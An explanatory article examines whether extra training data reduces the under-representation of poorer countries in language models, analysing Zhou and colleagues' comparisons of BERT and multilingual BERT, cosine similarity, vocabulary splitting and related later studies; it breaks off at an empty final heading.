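# Whether more training data corrects the under-representation of regions: multilingual BERT and later tests

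## Language models, word frequency and under-represented places

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a large body of text, called its corpus. No corpus covers all places equally. English text, for example, contains much more about France than about Togo. Models tend to form vaguer and less accurate representations of places that seldom appear in their corpus. If scarce text causes this problem, training on more text might correct it.

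In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) compared BERT, an English model that Google released in 2018, with multilingual BERT, a separate model trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. They found much the same imbalance between countries in both. They concluded that extra data does not easily remove such distortions (systematic errors in how similar a model's representations of two things are) and that every corpus introduces its own.

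It is easiest to see how rare mentions lead to poor representations in BERT, and much of the explanation also applies to current models, although BERT is older and much smaller. BERT has about 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion.

### One sentence on its way through BERT

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program splits the text into tokens, the units in the model's fixed vocabulary. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. "Ghana" is one of them, but "Andorra" is not, so the model receives it as two pieces, "And" and "orra". Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) give the Andorra example in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, the follow-up to their 2021 paper.

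Each token then becomes a list of 768 numbers. The token "Ghana" starts with the same numbers in every sentence. Twelve layers of computation revise them based on the words on both sides, so the final list for "Ghana" also reflects the farmers and the cocoa. The result is the word's embedding, and BERT produces a separate one for each sentence the word appears in. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes averaging the last four layers as common practice, and Zhou and colleagues computed their embeddings that way.

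To compare two embeddings, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them, the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

If each word had two numbers instead of 768, the cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be 24/25, or 0.96, and the cosine of (3, 4) and (4, −3) would be 0. A cosine near 1 is taken to mean that two words are close in meaning. However, Jurafsky and Martin note that the embeddings of such models all tend to point the same way, so two words picked at random can score close to 1. They add that cosine tends to understate the similarity people see between very frequent words. A score of 0.7 for Ghana and Togo is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the score for France and Belgium.

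Pre-training sets all of BERT's parameters. It is the first, general stage of training, on a corpus of 2.5 billion words from English Wikipedia and 800 million words from books. The main task is masked-word prediction. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, blanks out most of them, swaps a few for random tokens and leaves a few unchanged. For each chosen position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. If the original word is "Ghana", the penalty is −log P(Ghana), which is 3.9 if the model gave "Ghana" a probability of 2% and 0.7 if it gave 50%. The program adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty, and goes through the corpus about forty times.

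Training-data frequency, the number of times a word occurs in the corpus, affects how much practice a model gets at predicting that word. In text close to BERT's corpus, Zhou and colleagues counted 505,003 occurrences of "India" and 13,829 of "Barbados". BERT is trained to predict a random 15% of the tokens in its text, so in each pass it would have to predict "India" about 76,000 times and "Barbados" about 2,000 times.

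The fill-in-the-blank training task itself also rewards a lean towards countries that are mentioned often. "Farmers in ___ grow cocoa" has several right answers, including Brazil and Indonesia, and the model lowers its average penalty by favouring the name that appears most often in such sentences in the corpus.

The models behind today's chatbots predict the next token instead of a hidden one, but this difference matters little here. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency in the pre-training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this link appears early and strengthens during training. This is a correlation, and facts that writers often repeat may also be easier to learn for other reasons, but the result is expected from how these models are trained.

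### A skewed corpus makes a skewed vocabulary

*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the usual way to build a model's vocabulary, which BERT's method shares with many current ones. The procedure starts from small pieces, keeps merging neighbouring pieces according to how often they occur in the corpus, and stops when the vocabulary is full. As a result, frequent strings end up whole while rare ones stay in pieces. For BERT, the threshold was roughly 10,000 occurrences.

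Zhou and colleagues used this to gauge what BERT's corpus was about. They checked which cities with more than 100,000 people had their own token, and found that 2 of 92 did in Nigeria and 46 of 67 did in the United Kingdom. The books and encyclopedia articles in the corpus were about other places, and their language cannot fully explain the gap, since Nigeria has the world's fourth-largest population of English speakers.

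The exact figures depend on the counting method. In 2022 the same researchers counted only one-word names and found one of 89 Nigerian cities, Lagos, in the vocabulary, against 53 of 64 British ones. The 2021 paper put every continent except North America and Europe below 6%, but the recount put Oceania at 75%, based on only 20 cities, most of which must be Australian. Some British city names, such as "Reading" and "Derby", are also ordinary words, and every use of the word counts towards the token. Allowing for these problems would come nowhere near removing the gap between Nigeria and Britain.

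Splitting a name into pieces does less harm than one might think. In the 2021 paper, a simple classifier had to identify a word from one of its embeddings, and it erred on 4% of split words and 17% of whole ones. Whole words are harder to identify because they are the frequent ones, with many uses, while BERT draws enough from the later pieces of a split word to tell it from others with the same beginning. The city count is therefore more useful as a gauge of the corpus than as evidence of harm. One real handicap is that BERT cannot fill a single blank with a split name, so it can answer "Ghana" but never "Andorra". Later text does not change that. *The African Language Tax* (2026) notes that developers fix a vocabulary when they train the model, and users cannot alter it afterwards without changing the model.

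Newer models are trained on far larger corpora, but these still mention some countries much more than others. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, report 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the corpus of OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data. Luxembourg has far more mentions per inhabitant, so whether it is under-represented depends on the measure, but the raw count is more relevant to what a model can learn. The datasets that researchers build for particular language tasks are also uneven. In the catalogue *AtlasNLP* (2026), five countries (the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany) account for 36.4% of all links between a dataset and a country it represents, and 39 of 197 countries have none.

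### Four meanings of "more data"

Suppose, as an invented example, that a corpus mentions country A a million times and country B ten thousand times. "More data" can mean at least four things, which affect the two counts quite differently.

| Change to the corpus | Mentions of A | Mentions of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 to 1 |
| Twice as much of the same mixture | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 100 to 1 |
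| Text in new languages | More | Perhaps more | Depends on what their writers cover |
| 40,000 further mentions of B | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 20 to 1 |
| Changed mixture, same size | 505,000 | 505,000 | 1 to 1 |

Doubling the corpus without changing its mixture doubles the mentions of B but leaves B's share unchanged. Whether that helps depends on whether learning about B requires a certain number of mentions or a certain density of them. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) gives a reason to think density matters. It cites earlier work reporting that models continually forget facts during pre-training, and retain a fact only if it appears again before they have forgotten it. Doubling the corpus in this way does not bring the mentions of B closer together.

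*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tested how well a series of small models, trained with increasing amounts of computing power, reproduced people's survey answers and choices. Scale reliably helped overall, but simulations of opinion in Pakistan and Myanmar improved less than those of well-represented populations. More computing power allows for a bigger model as well as more text, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of more data. The results do suggest that scaling alone can widen a gap between populations even while most scores rise.

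Multilingual BERT added text in new languages, which helps country B only if people who write in those languages write about B. Developers also often give small languages extra weight. When they choose text for building a multilingual vocabulary, they may replace each language's natural share *p* with a share proportional to *p* raised to the power α. Jurafsky and Martin cite 0.3 as a value for α that works well. With two languages at 99% and 1%, this raises the smaller one to about 20%. Even such a large increase in a language's share does not guarantee more text about a particular place.

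Adding text about under-represented places directly increases how often they appear in the training data. Researchers usually do this through continued pre-training, which means training a finished model further on chosen text, using the same method as before. Zhou and colleagues tried this in 2022 with twenty countries. The approach requires someone to choose the places, and enough text about them has to exist.

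Changing the mixture of training text while keeping its size fixed separates the effect of proportion from that of quantity, whereas the other changes mostly alter both. In one such test, Chan and colleagues trained models of 163 million parameters from scratch on 1.1 billion tokens and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The OLMo-2 corpus mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, which has some fifteen times the area. Early in training, the models picked the country mentioned more often. They then chose according to the countries' position in the question, and only later by area. When the researchers selected text in which all countries occurred about equally often, the early preference for frequently mentioned countries became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner.

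This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the frequencies themselves and saw the behaviour change. However, the task is narrow, and models this small learned it only because a small proportion of the training sentences stated the right answers. Chan and colleagues also concede that evening out the mentions changes the subject matter, replacing passages on United States politics with passages on fruit in Madagascar. They found the same order of phases in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they could only observe those models, not change the frequencies in their training text.

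### Three ways to get a place wrong

A model may fail to tell place names apart. In BERT's embeddings, the names of African and South American countries lie closer to other country names than North American ones do. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead maps countries by how similarly models respond to them across many tasks. African countries sit close together on that map as well, but Western European countries form one of its densest clusters. The pattern therefore depends on whether one measures embeddings or responses. Closeness is also not always an error, because some countries really are alike for some purposes.

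A model may lack facts about under-represented places. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same statistical questions about different countries. In English, the models on average answered 20% correctly for Nigeria and about 50% for the United States and the United Kingdom.

A model may also have unwanted associations, linking a place with a cliché or reducing it to one of its parts. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes travel recommendations that left out eight of the world's sub-regions. Every reference to Northern Europe was to London, while Northern Africa appeared less often but was represented by five cities, including Marrakech. Plentiful text about a region evidently does not guarantee a varied picture of it. More data could even make this problem worse, since a model that learns its corpus more faithfully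 also learns more of its clichés.

Experiments on added data differ in what they add and which of these failures they measure, so their results cannot be directly combined into one conclusion. For example, a model could learn Nigeria's fertility rate from new text but still recommend only Lagos to tourists. Another could have clearly distinct embeddings for Ghana and Togo but be unable to give either country's population correctly.

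## How BERT represents the names of countries

BERT gives a word a different embedding in each sentence, so each word corresponds to a cloud of points. Most of the 2021 paper by Zhou and colleagues examines how the size of this cloud depends on how often an ordinary English word appears in the training data, and the paper's claim about countries builds on that. Frequent words have wide clouds, and a wide cloud tends to lower a word's cosine similarity to other words. Countries mentioned often in the training data therefore look distinct, while the others look alike. Some of these steps have stronger evidence than others.

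### Rare words are easier to identify

The first experiment was the word-identification test mentioned earlier, known as an identity probe. Zhou and colleagues drew 24,000 words at random and trained 24 classifiers, each choosing among 1,000 words, to keep the task manageable. Each classifier was trained on one example of each of its words and tested on ten new examples of each. Overall accuracy was 90%. The error rate was 3% for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times in the training text and 40% for words that occurred more than 10 million times. It was also higher for words with more than ten dictionary senses (34%) than for words with only one (4%).

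A classifier trained on one occurrence of a word must estimate how far the rest of the word's cloud extends, which is easy when the cloud is compact. The result provides little evidence about whether BERT confuses countries with each other, because the researchers assigned words to classifiers at random and a classifier rarely had to choose between two country names. Country names also fall well within the extremes of word frequency. "India" occurs about half a million times, far less often than words in the 10-million group.

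### Frequent words take up more space

To measure the clouds directly, Zhou and colleagues took 500 words, computed an embedding for each word in ten sentences, and found the smallest sphere that holds all ten embeddings. The radius of this bounding ball rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency (r = 0.63), so log frequency accounts for about 40% (r²) of the variation in radius. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) later repeated the measurement on 39,621 words and found a correlation of 0.62. A few outlying points determine the size of a bounding ball, but other measures of spread, such as the average distance between pairs of embeddings, gave similar results.

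Both papers point out that increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by nearly 2,084. This is true in 768 dimensions (1.01^768), but it makes the differences sound more dramatic than they are, because the arguments about similarity depend on the radius.

Frequent words also tend to have more senses, which could by itself widen their clouds. In the 2022 paper, frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in radius across one set of words, and the number of senses alone explained 45%. Together they explained 58%, so the two overlap heavily, but each explains some variation that the other doesn't.

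### Cosine similarity and human judgement

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a wide cloud pushes cosine similarity away from human judgments. They used a dataset in which ten people rated the similarity of two words, each shown in a sentence, from 0 to 10, and predicted those ratings from cosine similarity. The predictions tended to be too low for words with large bounding balls and too high for words with small ones. For "alcohol" and "chemistry", which have small balls, the predicted similarity was 5.8 and the human rating was 3.6. For "eliminate" and "out", which have large balls, the prediction was 0.76 and the rating was 4.4.

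The researchers split the pairs into four groups by human rating. The correlation between ball size and error was 0.42 for the pairs that people found most alike and between 0.24 and 0.31 for the other groups, so ball size explained at most about 18% of the variation in the error within a group. Part of this correlation may be automatic, because in one place the paper describes the ball as enclosing both words. If a single ball surrounds the two clouds, words that lie far apart need a larger ball and also tend to have a lower cosine. The direct correlation between error and word frequency avoids this problem, and it was only 0.10 to 0.20.

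The 2022 study of cosine provides better evidence that cosine seems to understate the similarity of frequent words in BERT. Zhou and colleagues used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, and experts had labelled whether the word has the same meaning in both. Among pairs with the same label, cosine was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency, after controlling for its number of senses, part of speech and form. In the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, the experts judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, while a cosine cut-off tuned to best match the labels overall classed 25% as the same.

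### Why a wider cloud might lower similarity

Zhou and colleagues offered a geometric explanation in two dimensions. Draw a circle of radius *r* whose centre *x* lies at distance |*x*| from the origin. Cosine depends only on direction, so what matters is how wide the circle looks from the origin. Half of that width is the angle

$$\theta = \arcsin\frac{r}{|x|}$$

If the centre is at distance 10, a radius of 3 gives an angle of about 17.5 degrees. A radius 15% smaller, 2.55, gives about 14.8 degrees.

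If a second word lies 40 degrees from the centre of the circle, points in the larger circle can be anywhere from 22.5 to 57.5 degrees from it, with cosines from 0.92 down to 0.54. For the smaller circle, the cosines range from 0.90 to 0.58, so the larger circle allows both higher and lower similarities. The argument therefore bounds the range of distances but doesn't determine the average, and the claim that frequent words look less alike is about the average.

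The revised version in the 2022 study of cosine assumes that the second word always lies on the edge of the circle's field of view. A growing circle can then extend only away from that word, so a smaller share of its points stays within any fixed angle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this requires the embeddings to fill the circle in the same way as it grows, and that it does not explain why a frequent word has low similarity to itself across sentences.

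*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) gives a more useful result. For any token, the average squared length of its embeddings equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance. BERT rescales its embeddings in every layer (layer normalisation), so the average squared length is nearly the same for all tokens, particularly in the middle layers. Tokens with a wider spread, such as frequent ones, must therefore have means closer to the origin. The 2021 argument wrongly assumes a fixed centre, but correcting this strengthens the effect, because *r* goes up while |*x*| goes down.

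This also gives an estimate of the average similarity, in any number of dimensions. Let *s* be the squared length of a word's mean embedding divided by the average squared length of its embeddings. If all embeddings have about the same length, then for two words *a* and *b*

$$\text{average cosine} \approx \cos(\bar a, \bar b)\,\sqrt{s_a s_b}$$

where the bars denote means. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira give figures for "once", which is frequent and widely spread, and "winked", which is neither. Their values of *s* come to 0.49 and 0.83. Suppose that the means of two words have a cosine of 0.8. If both words were as compact as "winked", their average similarity would be about 0.67, and if both were as spread out as "once", about 0.39. So a wide spread is enough to make words look less alike, even if their typical meanings are equally close. The figures come from BERT's sixth layer, and the country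 studies used the last four, but the researchers found similar trends with frequency across layers.

### From words to countries

Zhou and colleagues based their hypothesis about countries on journalists' habit of often writing about Africa as if it were a single place. They measured the bounding balls of country names first in sentences from English Wikipedia, then with every name placed in the same sentences. The table gives the average radius for each region as a percentage of the North American average.

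| Region | Wikipedia sentences | Identical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 100% | 100% |
| Europe | 92% | 89% |
| Middle East | 92% | 92% |
| Asia | 91% | 89% |
| South America | 89% | 88% |
| Oceania | 87% | 88% |
| Central America and Caribbean | 85% | 87% |
| Africa | 85% | 87% |

The balls for African country names are 15% smaller than those for North American ones, but this comparison depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Central America and the Caribbean are counted separately, so North America is probably just the United States, Canada and Mexico. The gap between Europe and Africa is seven points in the Wikipedia sentences and only two in the identical sentences. The clearest pattern in the table is that a few North American names differ from those of all other regions.

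The radius also correlated with a country's gross domestic product (GDP) (r = 0.36). The balls for the 53 countries with a GDP below 10 billion dollars were on average 19% smaller than those for the United States and China.

To measure similarity, the researchers counted how many other country names had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with each name. The United States had 1, Canada 6 and Mexico 11. France had 12, Germany 19 and Spain 25, while Uganda had 30, Kenya 31 and Algeria 37. On average, North American names had 5 such neighbours and South American names 31. For Venezuela, the paper gives 51 in a table and 59 in the text, without explaining the difference. Either number is far above Guyana's 29, although English text almost certainly mentions Guyana less often than Venezuela, so frequency cannot be the only thing that determines these counts. Peru, with 23, also had fewer neighbours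 than Spain.

Rare words are easier to identify, even though the names of rarely mentioned countries lie closer together. Both can be true because identification depends on the distance between the centres of two clouds relative to the clouds' width. Suppose that two rare names have clouds of radius 1 with centres 3 apart, and two frequent names have clouds of radius 3 with centres 5 apart. The rare names are closer together, but a classifier can separate them perfectly because their clouds do not touch, whereas those of the frequent names overlap.

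Whether BERT conflates poorer countries depends on how its embeddings are used. A classifier trained on them could probably distinguish Uganda from Kenya easily, but a search tool that treats every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.7 as a match would return many more false matches for Uganda than for Canada.

### What the controls rule out

Canada's cloud may be wider than Uganda's only because Wikipedia's sentences about Canada are more varied, not because of what BERT learned. To check this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurements with templates such as "This year I want to visit [country name] and try their local cuisine". African, Oceanian, Central American and Caribbean names still had smaller balls than North American ones, and the counts of similar countries followed the same trend. The variety of the test sentences therefore cannot explain the whole difference, though it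 may explain part of the gap between Europe and Africa.

The researchers' explanation is that BERT's embedding of a frequent word records more about the surrounding sentence than that of a rare word. To test this, they inserted words at random positions in 30 sentences. They trained a classifier to identify each sentence from the embedding of a blank in that position, then tested it on the embeddings of actual words. Across 500 random words, the classifier was right 97% of the time. It erred on 4.5% of examples for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences in the training text and on less than 0.07% for words with more than 100,000.

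So the extra spread of frequent words contains information about the sentence and isn't just noise. One weakness is that words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences are too rare to have their own token, so BERT received them in pieces. The researchers used the embedding of the first piece, which might hold less about the sentence simply because it is only part of the word. Neither control shows why BERT treats frequent words this way. The cause could be the number of mentions or the variety of subjects that a frequent name appears with during pre-training.

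### Smaller effects in the follow-up

In their 2022 paper on countries, Zhou and colleagues limited the main comparison to the 134 country names that have their own token. They sorted these names by frequency and calculated the average cosine similarity within each tenth. The average was 0.610 in the least frequent tenth and 0.582 in the most frequent. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.028. Across all 134 names, frequency explained 8% of the variance in a country's average similarity to the others. When they repeated the analysis with twenty template sentences, such as "I live in" followed by the country's name, frequency explained 9%.

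Their fitted line shows how small the effect is. A country mentioned as often as India would have an average similarity of about 0.62 to the other countries, and one mentioned as often as Barbados about 0.64. In the identical sentences the values are 0.81 and 0.82. The gap shrinks by more than half when the sentences are the same, which the nearly equal percentages of variance conceal. (All the similarities vary less in identical sentences, so a smaller gap can explain as large a share.)

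Counting the neighbours with a similarity above 0.7 makes the differences between countries look much larger. In the follow-up, France had 21 such neighbours and Haiti had 59. If a country's similarities to the 133 others follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, moving the average from 0.62 to 0.64 would raise the count from about 21 to about 30. On that assumption, frequency would account for only a minor part of the difference between France and Haiti. The counts also depend on the set-up. In 2021, France had 12 neighbours, even though the list of countries was longer.

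Splitting names into pieces also affects how similar their embeddings are, and the direction of the effect depends on how researchers combine the pieces. If they average the embeddings of the pieces, split country names are more similar to one another than whole names are (0.668 against 0.628). If they use only the first piece, split names are less similar (0.589 against 0.625). Both differences are larger than the 0.028 between frequent and rare names. The 2021 study included split names and used the first piece, but a rerun with single-word names gave nearly the same results.

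GDP correlates at 0.82 with how often BERT's corpus mentions a country. Both correlate much more weakly with average similarity (−0.28 for GDP). The paper's title, *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, accurately describes the trend, but a country's wealth is a weak predictor of how distinct its name is in BERT. Because frequency and GDP are so closely correlated, these data can't separate the effect of being mentioned often from the effects of other differences in writing about rich countries.

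### How much of the distortion lies in cosine

The human ratings in these studies are for ordinary words, not for pairs of countries such as Uganda and Kenya or Canada and France. The claim that BERT distorts the similarities between countries is therefore an inference, and the size of any distortion is unknown. If cosine similarity understates how similar frequent words are in general, some of the apparent distinctness of the United States comes from the measure.

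Another problem with cosine in BERT is that a few "rogue" dimensions, with unusually large values, can dominate it, as Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite*. In BERT's eleventh layer, one of the four that the country studies averaged, the average cosine between two random tokens was 0.51, and one of the 768 dimensions contributed 88% of that. When the researchers removed this dimension, the cosines of the remaining 767 explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. Such dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to a token's position in the sentence, which have nothing to do with the meaning of a country's name.

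A simple remedy is to standardise the embeddings by subtracting the average from each dimension and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosine similarity closer to human ratings in all but BERT's early layers. The country studies used unstandardised embeddings, so we cannot tell from them how much of the pattern would remain after standardising. The identical sentences help somewhat, because they keep position and punctuation nearly constant.

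Standardising does not always change the ranking of pairs much. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) ranked pairs of expressions by cosine similarity before and after standardising. Across 20 tests of BERT and four other models, the two rankings correlated at 0.86 or higher in all but one, a test of Llama 2, where the correlation was 0.65. If country names behave like these expressions, standardising would mostly preserve their order, but the number of pairs above 0.7 could still change completely.

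A fixed cut-off works even less well for some newer models. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), pairs of unrelated questions had an average cosine above 0.90 in several Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. With a cut-off of 0.7, almost every pair would count as similar. The researchers subtracted this baseline before comparing models. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus raised a more basic objection. They proved that in some simple linear models, cosine similarities depend on technical choices made in training and can be arbitrary. Their proof does not cover BERT, but they warn that deep models may have similar problems.

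Attempts to correct cosine for frequency have had limited success. Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a formula that predicts human ratings from cosine and a few other features, which raised the share of variance explained from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala, 2023) instead multiplies cosine by a factor that grows with frequency. On the data used for tuning, this reduced the decline of cosine with frequency by 52% for pairs with the same meaning and 57% for pairs with different meanings. On new examples, it raised the share of same-meaning pairs correctly identified from 75% to 84%, but it also raised the share of identified pairs that were wrong from 36% to 39%.

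Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues attribute the problem to frequent words having longer embeddings. That explanation is doubtful because cosine similarity divides by length, so making an embedding longer does not change the score. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira also found that the mean embeddings of frequent tokens are shorter, at least in the middle layers. The correction can still work, since it raises the scores of frequent words whatever the cause, but it leaves those of rare words almost unchanged. Its inventors argue that embeddings of rare words are unreliable for lack of data, and that researchers should improve these embeddings instead of adjusting the scores. For rarely mentioned countries, that would mean training on more text that mentions them.

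Replacing cosine similarity altogether has so far brought little improvement. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposed a measure that gives its highest score when two embeddings rank their dimensions in the same order. It matched human ratings of sentences better than cosine in 71 of 77 tests, but by an average of only 0.29 points on a 100-point scale. The tests did not examine the effect of word frequency.

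Tests that do not use cosine similarity also show the disparity between countries. BERT is better at filling in the names of frequently mentioned countries. In the ten language models tested in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023), the probability a model gave to a country's name closely followed how often the training text mentioned that country.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, measured how accurately a place's latitude and longitude can be predicted from the embedding of its name. Using nearly 40,000 place names, they trained a linear formula to make the predictions and tested it on places held back from training. In the Pythia models, whose training data is public, the predictions were more accurate for places in countries that the corpus mentions often. The correlation was mild, and in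 the smallest model it was not statistically significant. Larger models were more accurate on every continent, but the errors became more unequal between countries.

Cosine similarity cannot have caused the imbalance that Godey and colleagues found, so correcting that measure would not remove it. However, the formula itself may favour regions with many places in its own training set, and encoding a town's location is different from having a distinct embedding for its country.

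## The test with multilingual BERT

To check whether more training text would reduce these differences between countries, Zhou and colleagues repeated their measurements on multilingual BERT (mBERT). They used Google's finished model rather than training their own, so they could not choose which text to add or hold other factors constant.

### Results by region

The table gives the average radius of the bounding balls for each region's country names. The left-hand columns show the published figures, which set North America to 100% in each model. The last two columns rescale them so that Europe is 100%.

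| Region | BERT | mBERT | Change | BERT (Europe = 100) | mBERT (Europe = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 100% | 100% | – | 109% | 112% |
| Europe | 92% | 89% | −3 | 100% | 100% |
| Middle East | 92% | 88% | −4 | 100% | 99% |
| Asia | 91% | 88% | −3 | 99% | 99% |
| South America | 89% | 91% | +2 | 97% | 102% |
| Oceania | 87% | 81% | −6 | 95% | 91% |
| Central America and Caribbean | 85% | 83% | −2 | 92% | 93% |
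| Africa | 85% | 83% | −2 | 92% | 93% |

Whether Africa's position got worse depends on which region it is compared with. On the published scale, six of the seven other regions, including Africa, fell further behind North America, and only South America caught up a little. But Africa and Central America each gained a point on Europe, and South America overtook it. The published figures are whole percentages, so rounding alone could account for a one-point change.

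Most of these changes could come from the baseline, North America, which has only three or so countries. If their balls grew by 3% on average and nothing else changed, Europe would drop from 92% to 89%, Asia from 91% to 88% and Africa from 85% to about 83%, almost exactly as in the table. One of the three balls growing by about 9% would be enough to cause this. The ball for "United States" presumably describes the word "United", because the researchers used the first token of any split name. Only South America and Oceania moved by clearly more than a shift in the baseline would explain.

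The paper gives no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether a change of two or three points exceeds chance variation. Switching BERT from Wikipedia sentences to identical ones lowered Europe's figure by three points and raised Africa's by two, and replacing BERT with mBERT changed most regions' figures by about as much. The paper gives no figures for mBERT on identical sentences, which might narrow the six-point gap between Europe and Africa as they did in BERT.

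Zhou and colleagues state that North American and European countries remained the most distinct in mBERT. They published counts of similar countries for Canada and Uganda in BERT, but none for mBERT. The missing counts matter because the size of a name's ball is only indirect evidence of whether a model conflates that country with others. Their 2022 follow-up reports similar behaviour in mBERT and in RoBERTa, a later English model, again without similarity figures. It does show that mBERT fills in the names of rich countries more accurately than those of poor ones.

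### Did the added text mention other countries more evenly?

The relationships between country names did change in mBERT, and Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that pre-training data can alter such distortions. They suggested that the inequalities persisted because the added text was not proportional across languages. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues went further, writing that the additional data "continues to amplify existing imbalances" because the next-largest Wikipedias after English were German, French and Polish.

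The explanation is plausible, but the researchers counted mentions of countries only in English text. Suppose that English text mentions France 50 times as often as Togo, and German text 80 times as often. Any mix of the two would have a ratio between 50 and 80, so adding German text would make the imbalance worse. If the ratio in French text were 20, adding French text would reduce the imbalance. Whether mBERT's corpus is more balanced than BERT's therefore depends on what each Wikipedia covers, and can't be determined from the Wikipedias' sizes alone. Godey and colleagues assume that text in more languages must have made another multilingual model's training data at least somewhat more geographically diverse, but they did not count mentions in that text either.

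Text about a country also doesn't always use its English name. German text about Germany uses "Deutschland", so it doesn't train mBERT directly on the word "Germany", while German text about Togo uses the same name as English. This might help explain the South American exception, because nine of the continent's twelve countries, including Argentina, Colombia and Venezuela, have the same name in Spanish as in English. But many Central American and Caribbean names, such as Guatemala, Honduras and Cuba, are also the same in Spanish, and that region gained at most a point relative to Europe. This explanation remains a guess without counts of the names in each language.

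### How Google built mBERT

Google trained multilingual BERT on the entire Wikipedia in each of the 104 languages, apart from user and discussion pages. It chose most of these languages because they had the largest Wikipedias. Because the Wikipedias vary enormously in size, Google wanted to avoid two problems. The model might learn languages with little text poorly if all the languages compete for the same parameters, but training on a tiny Wikipedia thousands of times would lead the model to memorise it.

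As a compromise, Google used the smoothing method described earlier, with an exponent of 0.7. If English has 1,000 times as much text as Icelandic, the ratio in training is 1,000^0.7, or about 126 to 1 (Google rounded this to 100). An exponent of 1 would leave the ratio at 1,000 to 1, while 0.3, which later developers preferred, would reduce it to about 8 to 1.

Smoothing balances languages, not countries. Icelandic articles about Togo become more frequent only in step with those about France and the United States.

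Google applied the same smoothing to the text it used to build the vocabulary. All 104 languages share one list of about 110,000 tokens (119,547 in the released version), roughly four times as many as BERT. The rest of the model is no bigger than BERT, with the same twelve layers and embeddings of 768 numbers.

### Several things changed at once

mBERT was trained on Wikipedia articles in 104 languages, including English, but not on the books that made up 24% of BERT's corpus. The 2021 paper incorrectly describes the training data as BERT's original data plus Wikipedia articles in 104 other languages.

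English was also a much smaller part of mBERT's training. Google gave 21% as an example of English's share of the combined text. If that is about right, smoothing lowered the share further, to about 9% if all the other Wikipedias were the same size and to a higher figure otherwise. BERT trained only on English, so if Google trained both models on the same number of examples, mBERT had between a fifth and an eleventh as many English examples as BERT. The country test used English names in English sentences, so mBERT may have had less training than BERT on the names that the researchers measured, even though its corpus was larger.

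mBERT also has to fit 104 languages into layers the same size as BERT's. In Google's own test of whether one sentence follows from another, mBERT scored 81.4% in English and the English-only model scored 84.2%. Somewhat weaker performance in English could affect how much mBERT encodes about the sentence around a country's name, and therefore the size of the ball.

The new vocabulary may also split country names differently, and this alone affects their embeddings. If a name is whole in one model and split in the other, its ball could therefore differ between the models for reasons unrelated to how much text mentions the country.

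Experiments on a later model show that such changes matter. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, introduced XLM-R, a successor to mBERT trained on web text in 100 languages. Before building it, they trained a series of smaller models to study the design choices separately. They scored most of these on the same sentence task, averaged over many languages:

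- Going from 7 languages to 100 in a model of fixed size lowered average accuracy from 71.8% to 67.7%. The researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality".
- Making the layers wider brought a 30-language model level with the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still lagged behind.
- Enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised accuracy by 2.8 points, even though the total number of parameters stayed the same.
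- Replacing Wikipedia with a much larger collection of web text improved a 7-language model of BERT's size, particularly in languages with little text.

None of these experiments measured how models represent countries, but they show that extra text and extra languages can have opposite effects. mBERT has both, so the extra text could have improved how it represents some countries while the extra languages cancelled the improvement. The larger vocabulary might also have improved how it represents some names, hiding a harmful effect of the text.

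The comparison also involves only one BERT and one mBERT, so even precise measurements of the balls could not show whether a difference comes from the training data or from the particular training run. Pre-training starts from random parameter values, and two models trained in the same way can behave differently. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) therefore recommends comparing training methods over several runs, and provides a statistical procedure that accounts for both the random start and the limited test data.

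### What the test supports, and how to improve it

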